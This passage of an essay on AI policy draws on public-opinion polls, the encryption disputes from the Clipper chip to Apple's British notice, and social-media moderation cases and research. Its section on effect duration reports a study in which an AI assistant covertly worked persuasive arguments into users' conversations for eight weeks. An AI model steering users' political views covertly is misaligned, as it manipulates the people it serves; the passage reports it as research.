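The parties differ more over competition with other countries. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter rules against American leadership, and a majority chose stricter rules even if China took the lead.

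Two questions from Toscano and Stone's survey show how much wording can matter. More voters agreed than disagreed with Sacks, by 35 to 21 percent, that helping American companies win means "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". Yet 62 percent thought state governments should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home, and state AI laws are a large part of the red tape Sacks wanted to remove. His wording appeals to winning and doesn't mention any rule that would be lost, while the other question presents regulation as a freedom of the states. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since a person could consistently want both faster permits for data centres and strict state laws on chatbots.

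The answer options also affect the results. AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from another group that campaigns for AI rules, reports that 81 percent of voters in states with close Senate races preferred guardrails and 6 percent preferred no regulation. Annenberg's poll also let people answer that the government was doing about the right amount, and a quarter chose that. Support for more regulation was therefore lower than in AIPI's poll, but outright opposition was below 10 percent in both.

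The industry's defenders distrust such polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, accuses the Democratic research firm Blue Rose of using leading questions and false choices to find messages that would help Democrats. The paper accepts that the public's economic worries are real. Its criticism is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages in campaigners' polls, but Fox, Annenberg and the seven-country study all found the same preference for safety.

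A poll can still leave out the conflict that opponents of regulation care about. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between safety and innovation, and Swartz asked them to choose between safety and a lead over China. They didn't ask whether the government should be able to stop a person from publishing a model or running one at home. The hypothetical proposals also didn't contain the kind of clause that hurt SB 1047, such as its perjury penalty.

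### How long the effects last

Survey experiments probably exaggerate the effect of wording in ordinary life, because they make people pay attention once and ask for their opinion straight away. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared this kind of survey with longer exposure. For eight weeks, an AI assistant tried to slip arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into its conversations with users. In a separate standard survey, 1,406 people had one open conversation about basic income or an unrelated subject. The conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. One likely reason is that the arguments seldom came up in participants' conversations during the longer experiment.

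Framing effects also fade. In their Patriot Act research, Chong and Druckman gave some people opposing messages days or weeks apart. Most were influenced more by the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. A liberty frame that reaches voters just before they decide could therefore matter more than its average effect suggests.

### Voters or legislators

The freedom argument may matter most to lawmakers. If voters had driven policy, the United States would probably have strict rules by now. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) points out that President Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025 even though voters wanted more regulation and Congress had just rejected a moratorium. Polls don't show how much people care, and an interest group that cares a lot can defeat a majority that cares only a little. This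 is why *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) advises campaigners to make AI a more prominent issue.

Politicians also split by party over AI regulation more than voters split by ideology, judging by the seven-country study. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that in 2022 and 2023 Republican local officials were clearly less supportive of AI regulation, including rules to ensure that systems are safe. In the seven-country study, people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs put safety ahead of innovation by a smaller margin than everyone else. Arguments about freedom and innovation may therefore appeal more to legislators than to their voters.

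Leaders' words don't necessarily change public opinion. PsyPost's *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* describes a study of three Republican responses to shootings: offering thoughts and prayers, blaming mental illness, and endorsing laws that take guns from dangerous people. None of them changed opinion on gun reform.

Researchers could tell the two routes apart by the order of events. If a frame works through voters, support for a bill should fall in the polls first, and legislators should change sides soonest where support fell most. If it works through coalitions, legislators will amend or abandon a bill while public opinion stays where it was. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws looks more like the coalition route. Voters already favoured regulation in polls before the vote, and the deal collapsed when Senator Blackburn withdrew her support. Misleading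 claims about SB 1047 probably also affected its wording. But senators read polls, and knowing that voters favoured regulation may have made it easier for them to abandon the moratorium. An experiment that sent randomly chosen legislators different arguments about the same AI bill, then compared their votes, would be better evidence than either case.

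## Encryption: police access against security for everyone

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American officials warned that criminals would use it to hide from the police, and critics answered that people have a right to private conversations. Both sides treated the question as a choice between safety and privacy. Over the next three decades, security researchers changed the argument by showing that other people can also exploit access built for the police, so police access can make everyone less safe.

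### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the call. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative that let the police decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to switch, and the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes this in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011).

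The government announced the new system, called key escrow, in April 1993. Each device would contain a tamper-resistant Clipper chip with its own permanent key. The government would keep a copy of that key, split between two agencies so that neither could use its share alone.

For every call, the two chips agreed on a new session key and used it to encrypt the conversation. They also had to exchange a 128-bit packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with that chip's permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits) that let the receiving chip check the packet. The sending chip encrypted the whole packet with another key, which all the chips shared.

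Police with a wiretap order would then work like this:

1. They record the scrambled call and the packet.
2. They unlock the packet with the common key and read the serial number.
3. They send the serial number to the two agencies, and each returns its share of the chip's permanent key.
4. They combine the shares, unlock the session key and decrypt the call.

Officials saw the chip as a gain for privacy. Nobody had to buy it, and NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, pointed out that most Americans had almost no protection on the telephone.

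The government could also pressure companies through export rules. Americans could legally make and use any encryption at home, but the law classed it as a munition, like rocket launchers. A company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and so did anyone who offered free encryption software on the internet. Products with Clipper chips could be exported freely. Blaze thinks the threat of losing foreign markets discouraged companies from building strong encryption into anything, which left Americans less secure too.

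### The flaw Blaze found

The NSA gave Blaze samples of a later device with the same functions and agreed to let him publish what he found. He wanted to know how the chips made people send the packet, since a criminal would prefer to leave it out. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid packet.

But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's permanent key, so it couldn't tell whether the locked session key inside the packet was genuine. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A caller could feed random packets to his own chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries, and then send that packet in place of the real one. The other chip would accept the call, which would still be encrypted with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but police who unlocked the packet would find a meaningless key.

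Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the number of tries, so a longer checksum would have fixed the flaw. Blaze doesn't think this would have saved Clipper. The store of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and criminals had no reason to choose a system the government had promised it could open. Clipper also needed special hardware just as ordinary software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T ever built a full product around Clipper. By the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules, so mass-market products could use strong encryption without a special licence.

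### What the Bernstein case settled

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a scientific paper, as source code and as instructions in plain English (LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence whatever form it took (Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*).

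In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech because it gave officials unlimited discretion and did not guarantee prompt decisions or court review. One of the two judges in the majority saw merit in the dissenting view that source code is often just a tool for operating a computer, and suggested that the Supreme Court might need to decide whether code is speech, as Internet Library explains.

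Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*), so it is not a binding precedent. The government loosened the rules a few months later, and the larger panel never ruled on the question. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it said that judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. People who argue that model weights are speech therefore have weaker legal support than they sometimes suggest.

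The panel's criticism of the licensing procedure may be more useful in the AI dispute than its view of code. The government's 2026 reviews of frontier models also have no published standard, no deadline for a decision and no clear route to a court. Officials would answer that the reviews are voluntary, whereas Bernstein was required to get a licence.

### Two kinds of security

After 2010, political leaders in the United States and Britain again asked for access to encrypted data. In reply, fifteen security experts, including Blaze, wrote *Keys Under Doormats*. In the short version, Neumann and colleagues (2015) say they do not object to lawful surveillance, but they argue that nobody knows how to build access that only the police can use, and they give three technical reasons.

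Modern systems delete each key immediately after use, a practice called forward secrecy, so a thief who breaks into a server today can't read yesterday's messages. If the police must be able to read old messages, someone has to keep the keys or a copy of the messages.

Police access also makes systems more complicated, and every new feature can interact with the others to create a weakness. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the access feature, and testing would be harder because the police would normally use it in secret.

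Finally, whoever keeps the keys becomes a target for hackers. Engineers usually protect very valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several holders, but the police want data quickly, which rules out both. Chinese hackers had already broken into a Google database that listed surveillance targets.

The experts think jurisdiction may be an even greater obstacle. If the United States and Britain can demand access, China can too, and a company would have to decide which governments should get it.

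The risk of stolen keys can change where compulsory access falls on the graph of harm against burden. Suppose, using invented figures, that compulsory access would prevent 10 units of harm from crime each year, but would also bring a 1 percent chance each year that someone steals the keys and causes 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm from theft is 20 units, so compulsory access makes people both less safe and less private, and nobody should want it. If the chance of theft were 0.2 percent, the expected harm would be 4 units, and people would again have to choose between safety and privacy. Neumann and colleagues don't estimate the real figures, but rely on engineering judgment and past break-ins.

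Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps. In autumn 2024, officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of those companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. That December, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised senior officials and others at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the company carrying the messages can't read.

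The FBI gave similar advice but kept to its position, recommending "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning systems that a company can still open for a court. The hackers also used ordinary weaknesses in network equipment and stole much more than wiretap data, so the intrusion doesn't prove that the wiretap law let them in. It does show that a foreign government will go after surveillance systems when it can reach them, as the experts had predicted.

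### What the police lose

The FBI's early forecasts were wrong. In 1992 it warned that within three years encryption might make 60 percent or more of its wiretaps unintelligible, Neumann and colleagues recall. Blaze found that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never kept them from the evidence. But that count covers only live wiretaps, so it leaves out locked phones, and it predates the adoption of encrypted messaging apps by billions of people. Investigators are also unlikely to seek a wiretap that they know will produce nothing.

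The best-known case began in December 2015, when a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's work iPhone but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. The FBI said it wanted to open a single phone, with a judge's approval, to investigate a mass murder. Apple replied that the software would work on other phones too, and that other governments would demand it once it existed.

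The day before the hearing in March, the FBI announced that an outside party had shown it another way in. It dropped the case a week later, so the courts never settled the question. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not tried all its internal options before going to court.

Other evidence favours the police. After a Saudi trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in 2019, the FBI needed about four months to open his phones and find that he had been in touch with al-Qaeda. Agents can lose track of other suspects in that time. The bureau damaged its own case by saying that it was locked out of nearly 7,800 devices in a year, a figure it later admitted was far too high. But even the lower estimates in the press exceeded a thousand.

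### Hacking with a warrant

The usual alternative to compulsory access is for police to get a warrant and exploit a flaw in one suspect's device, as the FBI did with the San Bernardino phone. This works because a message has to be readable somewhere, generally on the sender's or receiver's computer. Blaze prefers this to wiretapping whole networks because encryption still blocks mass interception, while investigators who have chosen a target can usually get what they need. Officials also have to justify each target.

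When the police keep a software flaw secret so they can exploit it, everyone else's devices stay vulnerable too. The NSA kept a Windows flaw for its own use until someone stole and published the tool that exploited it. In May 2017, criminals used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Useful flaws are also expensive. The FBI reportedly paid about $900,000 for a way into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, more than most local police forces could afford.

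Police hacking can be broad even with a warrant. In 2015 the FBI took over a child abuse website called Playpen, kept it running for about two weeks and used one warrant to hack more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. The operation led to hundreds of arrests, but several judges found the warrant invalid, and prosecutors dropped at least one case rather than reveal how the hacking software worked.

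### Britain's order to Apple

Under a 2016 law, British ministers can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to assist investigations. They gave Apple one concerning its online backup service, iCloud. Apple had introduced an option called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so the company can't read the backups even if a court orders it to. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that Apple withdrew the option in Britain in February 2025, apparently to comply.

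American officials objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and the company began another in July 2026, as Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount in their judgment for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases.

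The government had argued that even admitting that the notice existed would damage national security. On 19 November the tribunal rejected this and confirmed that Apple had received the notice. In the first half of 2027, it will consider whether the notice is lawful. Two members of the US Congress had complained to the tribunal that Britain let Apple discuss the matter with the vice president and the attorney general, but not discuss it in any detail with Congress.

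Once the secret was out, the government openly argued that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a serious argument from non-domination, because Apple put the keys out of the courts' reach as well as its own, and no voter had a say in that decision. But law-abiding people in Britain have lost protection against anyone who breaks into Apple. Anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that users elsewhere could still turn on the option two days after the ruling, so a foreign criminal can keep the protection that British users have lost.

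Ministers may have had a less drastic option. In 2018 two officials of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that messaging companies could silently add the police to a suspect's chat as an extra participant, which would avoid a store of master keys. Martin notes that they also doubted criminals would switch services just because they knew such a scheme existed. Critics replied that the company would have to build software that misleads users about who is in the conversation, and that an intruder could use it too.

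### The European scanning proposal

Hacking and notices like Apple's help the police once they have a suspect. The police may never learn of people who share child abuse images in private messages unless a company finds the images. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that could have required companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones, for such images. Opponents call it "Chat Control".

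Scanning end-to-end encrypted messages means checking them on the user's device, before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, says the technology for matching known images is effective and protects privacy. A group of security researchers described the technique as, in effect, bulk interception spread across every device. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports both views.

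A temporary EU rule already lets companies choose to scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026)). The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, warned the same day that investigations would suffer (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). The rule lapsed on 3 April. In July the EU restored it until April 2028, with the Parliament's exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages (CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*).

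Negotiators are now arguing about permanent rules.

| | Most national governments and the Commission | The Parliament's negotiators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides to scan | The company | A judge |
| Whose messages | Any user's | Those of specific suspects |
| What the search looks for | Known images, and for many governments also new images and attempts to groom children | Known images only |
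| May the company refuse? | Yes | No |

The voluntary version respects companies' negative liberty but leaves their users exposed to searches without suspicion. The compulsory version takes away the companies' choice but requires a judge to approve each search. The German bar association likewise says that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies may decline to carry it out.

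By the summer negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages altogether, and the researchers seemed to have won the main argument. Then on 1 December a leaked proposal from Ireland, which is chairing the governments' side, dropped the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the bar association fears companies could then scan on users' devices. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter urging the EU to give up untargeted scanning. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December but may not agree by then, in which case the temporary rule would continue.

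### What carries over to AI

The security argument applies almost unchanged to people's conversations with AI models, which are private communications. If a government required AI companies to keep every conversation readable for the police, the stored conversations would attract the same thieves as a store of keys. Identity checks on dangerous functions create a smaller version of this risk, since somebody would hold a list of everyone who had asked a model for attack code. Neumann and colleagues advise governments to publish exact technical requirements before they legislate, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses, and this advice would also suit rules on AI.

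The argument is much weaker against limits on who may obtain a capable model. Encryption protects the people who use it and harms others only by hiding evidence, while a model that is good at hacking or virology can help its user attack someone. Opponents of restrictions on models therefore have to show that defenders would lose more than attackers, whereas supporters of encryption could reasonably assume that controls make everyone less secure.

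The FBI's failed forecast is also an imperfect guide to whether warnings about AI will prove wrong. Wiretapping survived because investigators found other ways to get the same messages. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, governments would need a substitute for the missing safeguard, and vaccines take much longer to produce than warrants take to obtain.

AI also depends on scarce hardware, so Leicht thinks governments can control it more easily than they could control encryption. Anyone could copy encryption software for free, so export rules restrained few besides companies that had something to lose. A November 2026 article in Reason compares limits on open-weight models with the encryption controls of the 1990s. The comparison is fair for published models small enough to run at home, but less convincing for the largest ones. As computing gets cheaper, though, home users will be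 able to run more of these large models, and a government that wants to control them will face the same problem that made the export rules fail.

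## Social media moderation: how safety came to be called censorship

Unlike the fight over encryption, which was about who may read private messages, the fight over social media has been about who may speak in public. It gave the AI debate much of its vocabulary. By June 2025, the US commerce secretary was complaining about "censorship" as he renamed a government office that tested AI models.

### How moderation became political

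Every large platform removes some posts. Section 230, an American law passed in 1996, lets platforms do this without becoming liable for everything their users write. Much of this work deals with spam, fraud, threats and child abuse images, and few people object to it.

Disputes arose over legal posts that companies judged false or hateful. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) banned Holocaust denial, which it had previously allowed, and most platforms began removing or limiting false claims about Covid-19. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, most large platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts.

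Companies sometimes got these decisions wrong. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about the contents of Hunter Biden's laptop, and its chief executive soon admitted that this was a mistake. Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the Covid virus, then stopped doing so in May 2021. Leaving everything up also does harm. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that false claims about Covid vaccines reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by more than six percentage points.

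Federal officials talked to the platforms regularly during this period. White House staff urged them, in public and in private, to do more about vaccine misinformation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts, and the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA discussed election rumours with them. Officials saw this as passing on warnings in an emergency, but their critics thought the government was getting private companies to suppress speech that the First Amendment bars it from suppressing itself.

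### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of officials and agencies. Lower courts largely agreed and ordered officials to stop coercing the platforms. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three, holding that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a personal stake that a court order could protect. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

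To get an order against future conduct, the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) had to show a substantial risk that a particular official would press a particular platform, which would then restrict a particular plaintiff's speech. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the evidence repeatedly failed to establish one or another of these steps. It noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' Covid posts before the officials' contacts with them started. By the time the plaintiff with the best evidence sued in 2022, those contacts had mostly died down. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

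The states got part of what they wanted in March 2026, when the Trump administration settled. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* describes a censorship campaign "stemming directly from the President of the United States". The settlement bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish five platforms unless they suppress protected speech, and from unilaterally directing or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026) explains that officials may still send platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, provided they don't attach a threat.

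The settlement is narrower than people celebrating it suggested. It lasts ten years and covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. It names three agencies, but not the FBI or the White House, although much of the complaint was about the White House. Its ban on threats covers only those meant to get posts suppressed, so an official who threatened a company for moderating too much might not breach it.

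The problem of proving causation in *Murthy* would probably come up again with AI. Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 in 2026 would struggle to show that officials caused the delay, because the government only asked for it and OpenAI made the decision. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue over the Pentagon's blacklisting because the government acted against the company directly.

### Moody v. NetChoice

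Florida and Texas passed laws to stop the platforms themselves from censoring. Under Florida's law, large platforms could not ban political candidates or make their posts less visible. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged both laws. One appeals court sided with the companies. Another sided with Texas and held that there is no constitutional right to "censor what people say".

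On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out both rulings and sent the cases back. The companies had asked the courts to strike down the laws entirely, so the courts had to weigh all the laws' unconstitutional uses against the legitimate ones. The lower courts had considered little besides news feeds, though the laws might also apply to private messaging and online marketplaces.

Justice Elena Kagan then explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. She wrote that a platform makes expressive choices protected by the Constitution when it chooses and orders posts under its own guidelines, and that a state may not override those choices "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Five of the nine justices joined this part in full, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v.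 NetChoice, LLC* (2024) reports that Alito called it nonbinding because the Court did not need it to decide the case.

Together, the two cases leave most of the power with the companies. A user who loses an account generally has no constitutional claim against the platform, because the platform is exercising its own rights. The user can sue the government only by proving that officials were behind the decision. An AI company that trains its model to decline certain subjects could make an argument similar to the platforms', though a less certain one. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI system decide what is hateful.

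### What people want companies to remove

After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk cut its moderation staff heavily and repeatedly said that people wanted this. Surveys only partly support his claim.

In late 2021 Kozyreva and colleagues asked 2,564 Americans to judge 16 invented cases each, deciding whether to remove the posts and what to do about the account. The cases varied at random in their subject, the harm that followed, the account's number of followers and whether the person had posted similar material before.

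| Subject of the false posts | Chose to remove the posts (%) | Chose to suspend the account (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change denial | 58 | 35 |
| Claims against vaccines | 66 | 44 |
| Denial of the 2020 election result | 69 | 49 |
| Holocaust denial | 71 | 51 |

Severe consequences, such as deaths, made people 19 percentage points more likely to suspend the account than no consequences did, and a repeated offence made them 17 points more likely. The poster's political party had little effect on these decisions. Republicans chose to remove fewer posts than Democrats and split about evenly on most subjects, but a majority of them removed Holocaust denial. When the researchers asked people to choose between protecting free expression and stopping disinformation, 47 percent chose free expression, though many of them evidently made exceptions when judging specific cases.

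These results probably overstate support for real removals, because the researchers told people what harm the posts had caused, which moderators almost never know. Similarly, people may readily agree to block an AI model that has helped to kill someone but disagree about one that might do so.

People were much less willing to act against abuse. Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, showed 5,130 Americans a post that was rude, intolerant or threatening towards a gay couple, a billionaire or a devout Christian. Participants could choose to leave the post alone, label it, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend its author. Compared with a critical but polite post, rudeness and intolerance each raised support for taking any action by about 19 percentage points, and a threat of violence raised it by 42. Across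 the kinds of abuse, 58 percent wanted some action when the target was gay, 36 percent when the target was Christian and 21 percent when it was a billionaire. A second experiment with 3,734 people, in which the target was a Democrat or a Republican, had similar results. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Americans overall, so national demand is probably lower.

The two studies may have reached different results partly because their participants were asked different questions. Kozyreva's participants read what a post had led to, then chose between removing it and doing nothing. Pradel's had milder options and were not told about any consequences. In both studies, people seemed to care more about physical harm than about offence.

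*Illusory interparty disagreement*, an experiment with 3,357 Americans in December 2023, found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which hate speech to remove but did not know it.

Support for restrictions has since fallen. The Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reports that 60 percent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information even at some cost to freedom of information, down from 65 percent in 2023, and 51 percent wanted the government to do so, down from 55. Almost all of the fall was among Democrats, whose support for government restrictions dropped from 70 to 58 percent. Over four surveys, their support was highest while Joe Biden was president and lowest under Trump. The drop seems to reflect worry about who would define false information more than a change of mind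 about false information itself.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025), in *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, surveyed ten countries in late 2024 and asked people to place themselves on a scale from free speech (0) to protection from harm (100). Americans averaged 42, near the free speech end of the group, while Swedes averaged 37 and South Africans 56. Even so, 63 percent of Americans would ban speech that incites violence, compared with about 80 percent across all ten countries. The researchers call "free speech vs. censorship" a misleading choice.

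Whether people see moderation as legitimate also depends on who decides. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate different panels that might judge whether a post was harmfully misleading, supposing they disagreed with the verdict. On a seven-point scale, subject experts averaged about 4.2. The head of the social media company scored 1.4 points lower, no better than deciding by coin flip. Small panels of ordinary people fell in between, but large panels whose members had passed a knowledge test and discussed the case did about as well as experts. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still more than they trusted a basic panel of ordinary people.

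### Reasons and appeals

Meta had already tried to take the final say over content away from its chief executive. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and funded it through a trust so that the company could not easily withdraw the money. A user who has lost an appeal inside the company can ask the board to hear the case. Meta must follow the board's decision on the post but can reject its policy advice.

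The board overturned Meta in 14 of its first 20 decisions. In May 2021 it criticised Meta for suspending Trump indefinitely, a penalty that Meta's published rules did not include, and Meta then limited the suspension to two years. But users sent the board more than a million appeals over the period of those first decisions, so it heard almost none of them. Because the board picks unusual cases, its high reversal rate is also a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong.

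The European Union's Digital Services Act, the law Vance attacked in Paris, gives similar rights to everyone. Since February 2024 it has worked like this:

1. A platform that removes or demotes a post must tell the user which rule it applied and why.
2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint.
3. A user who loses can go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, or to a court.

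In the first half of 2025, out-of-court dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. They overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. People who pursue a dispute this far probably have stronger cases than most, and platforms may ignore the rulings, which aren't binding. Platforms can also make their own appeals process useless. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain themselves or attach evidence when they appealed.

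In Pettit's terms, these rights reduce domination without deciding what anyone may say. The same Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content and lets the Commission fine the largest ones up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Critics think companies will remove lawful posts to be safe. Appeals correct some of those mistakes, but only for users who complain.

### Filters that users choose

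Users could also decide for themselves what to see. The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to labelling services that other users run, then choose whether to hide, blur or show whatever those services label. People can still publish posts that get labelled, and readers can choose to see them.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes DIY-MOD, a tool that alters posts to suit each reader. It can blur part of a post, cover it or rewrite it. Rewriting often failed because a post entirely about an upsetting subject means nothing once that subject is removed, so the tool frequently covered the text instead.

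Filtering seems to change what people see more than what they do. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports this result from two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. This is a modest success for people who just want a calmer feed, but filtering is much less useful against falsehoods, because someone who believes a false claim about vaccines has no reason to filter it out. A filter also doesn't protect people from others who read a post and then harm them, which is the kind of harm that most worries people about AI and weapons.

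### Community Notes

X, as Musk renamed Twitter, relies on its users to correct each other. Volunteers write a short note under a misleading post, and other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful. The post stays up, and the note appears only if people who usually disagree both rate it highly. In simplified form, the software assumes that

predicted rating = baseline + the note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

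The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. X shows a note once its helpfulness score reaches about 0.4. In the invented example below, 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and the baseline is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group who rated it helpful | 100% | 80% |
| Smaller group who rated it helpful | 0% | 80% |
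| All raters who rated it helpful | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does it appear? | No | Yes |

Both notes have the same overall approval, but the software attributes much of Note A's support to politics. A majority therefore can't use notes to shout down a minority, which is the main reason the design appeals to people who distrust fact-checkers.

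Evidence on whether notes work is mixed. In Twitter's own tests during the pilot, people who saw a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the misleading post. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) recounts that another analysis, after the company extended notes to the whole platform, found no significant drop, probably because notes arrived too late. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study of 2.2 million posts in which notes took 24 hours on average to appear, while 99 percent of the misleading posts had a debunking reply within two hours. A 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues fits this explanation, since it found that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared, but by only about a tenth over the post's whole life.

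Users are more likely to delete a post that has received a note, but they don't seem to post fewer misleading claims afterwards. According to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), their later posts drew fewer replies for a while. The system also depends on a small number of very active contributors, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examines how much their ratings affect it. On the most divisive subjects, the two sides may never agree on a note.

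### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and adopt user-written notes like those on X. It would drop some restrictions on talk about immigration and gender, but keep automatically removing illegal and very serious content, such as terrorism, child abuse, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait for someone to report them. He said there had been "too much censorship" and acknowledged that Meta would now catch less bad material.

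Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 gives some idea of the tradeoff between mistaken enforcement and harmful content. The company said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States compared with the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of what people viewed on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from about the same level to 0.09 percent.

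Those figures aren't enough to conclude that Meta gave up very little safety for a good deal of freedom. Meta measures violations against its own rules, so an insult that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation. A company that removes fewer posts will also remove fewer by mistake, even if it judges each one no better than before. Outsiders can't easily check either figure.

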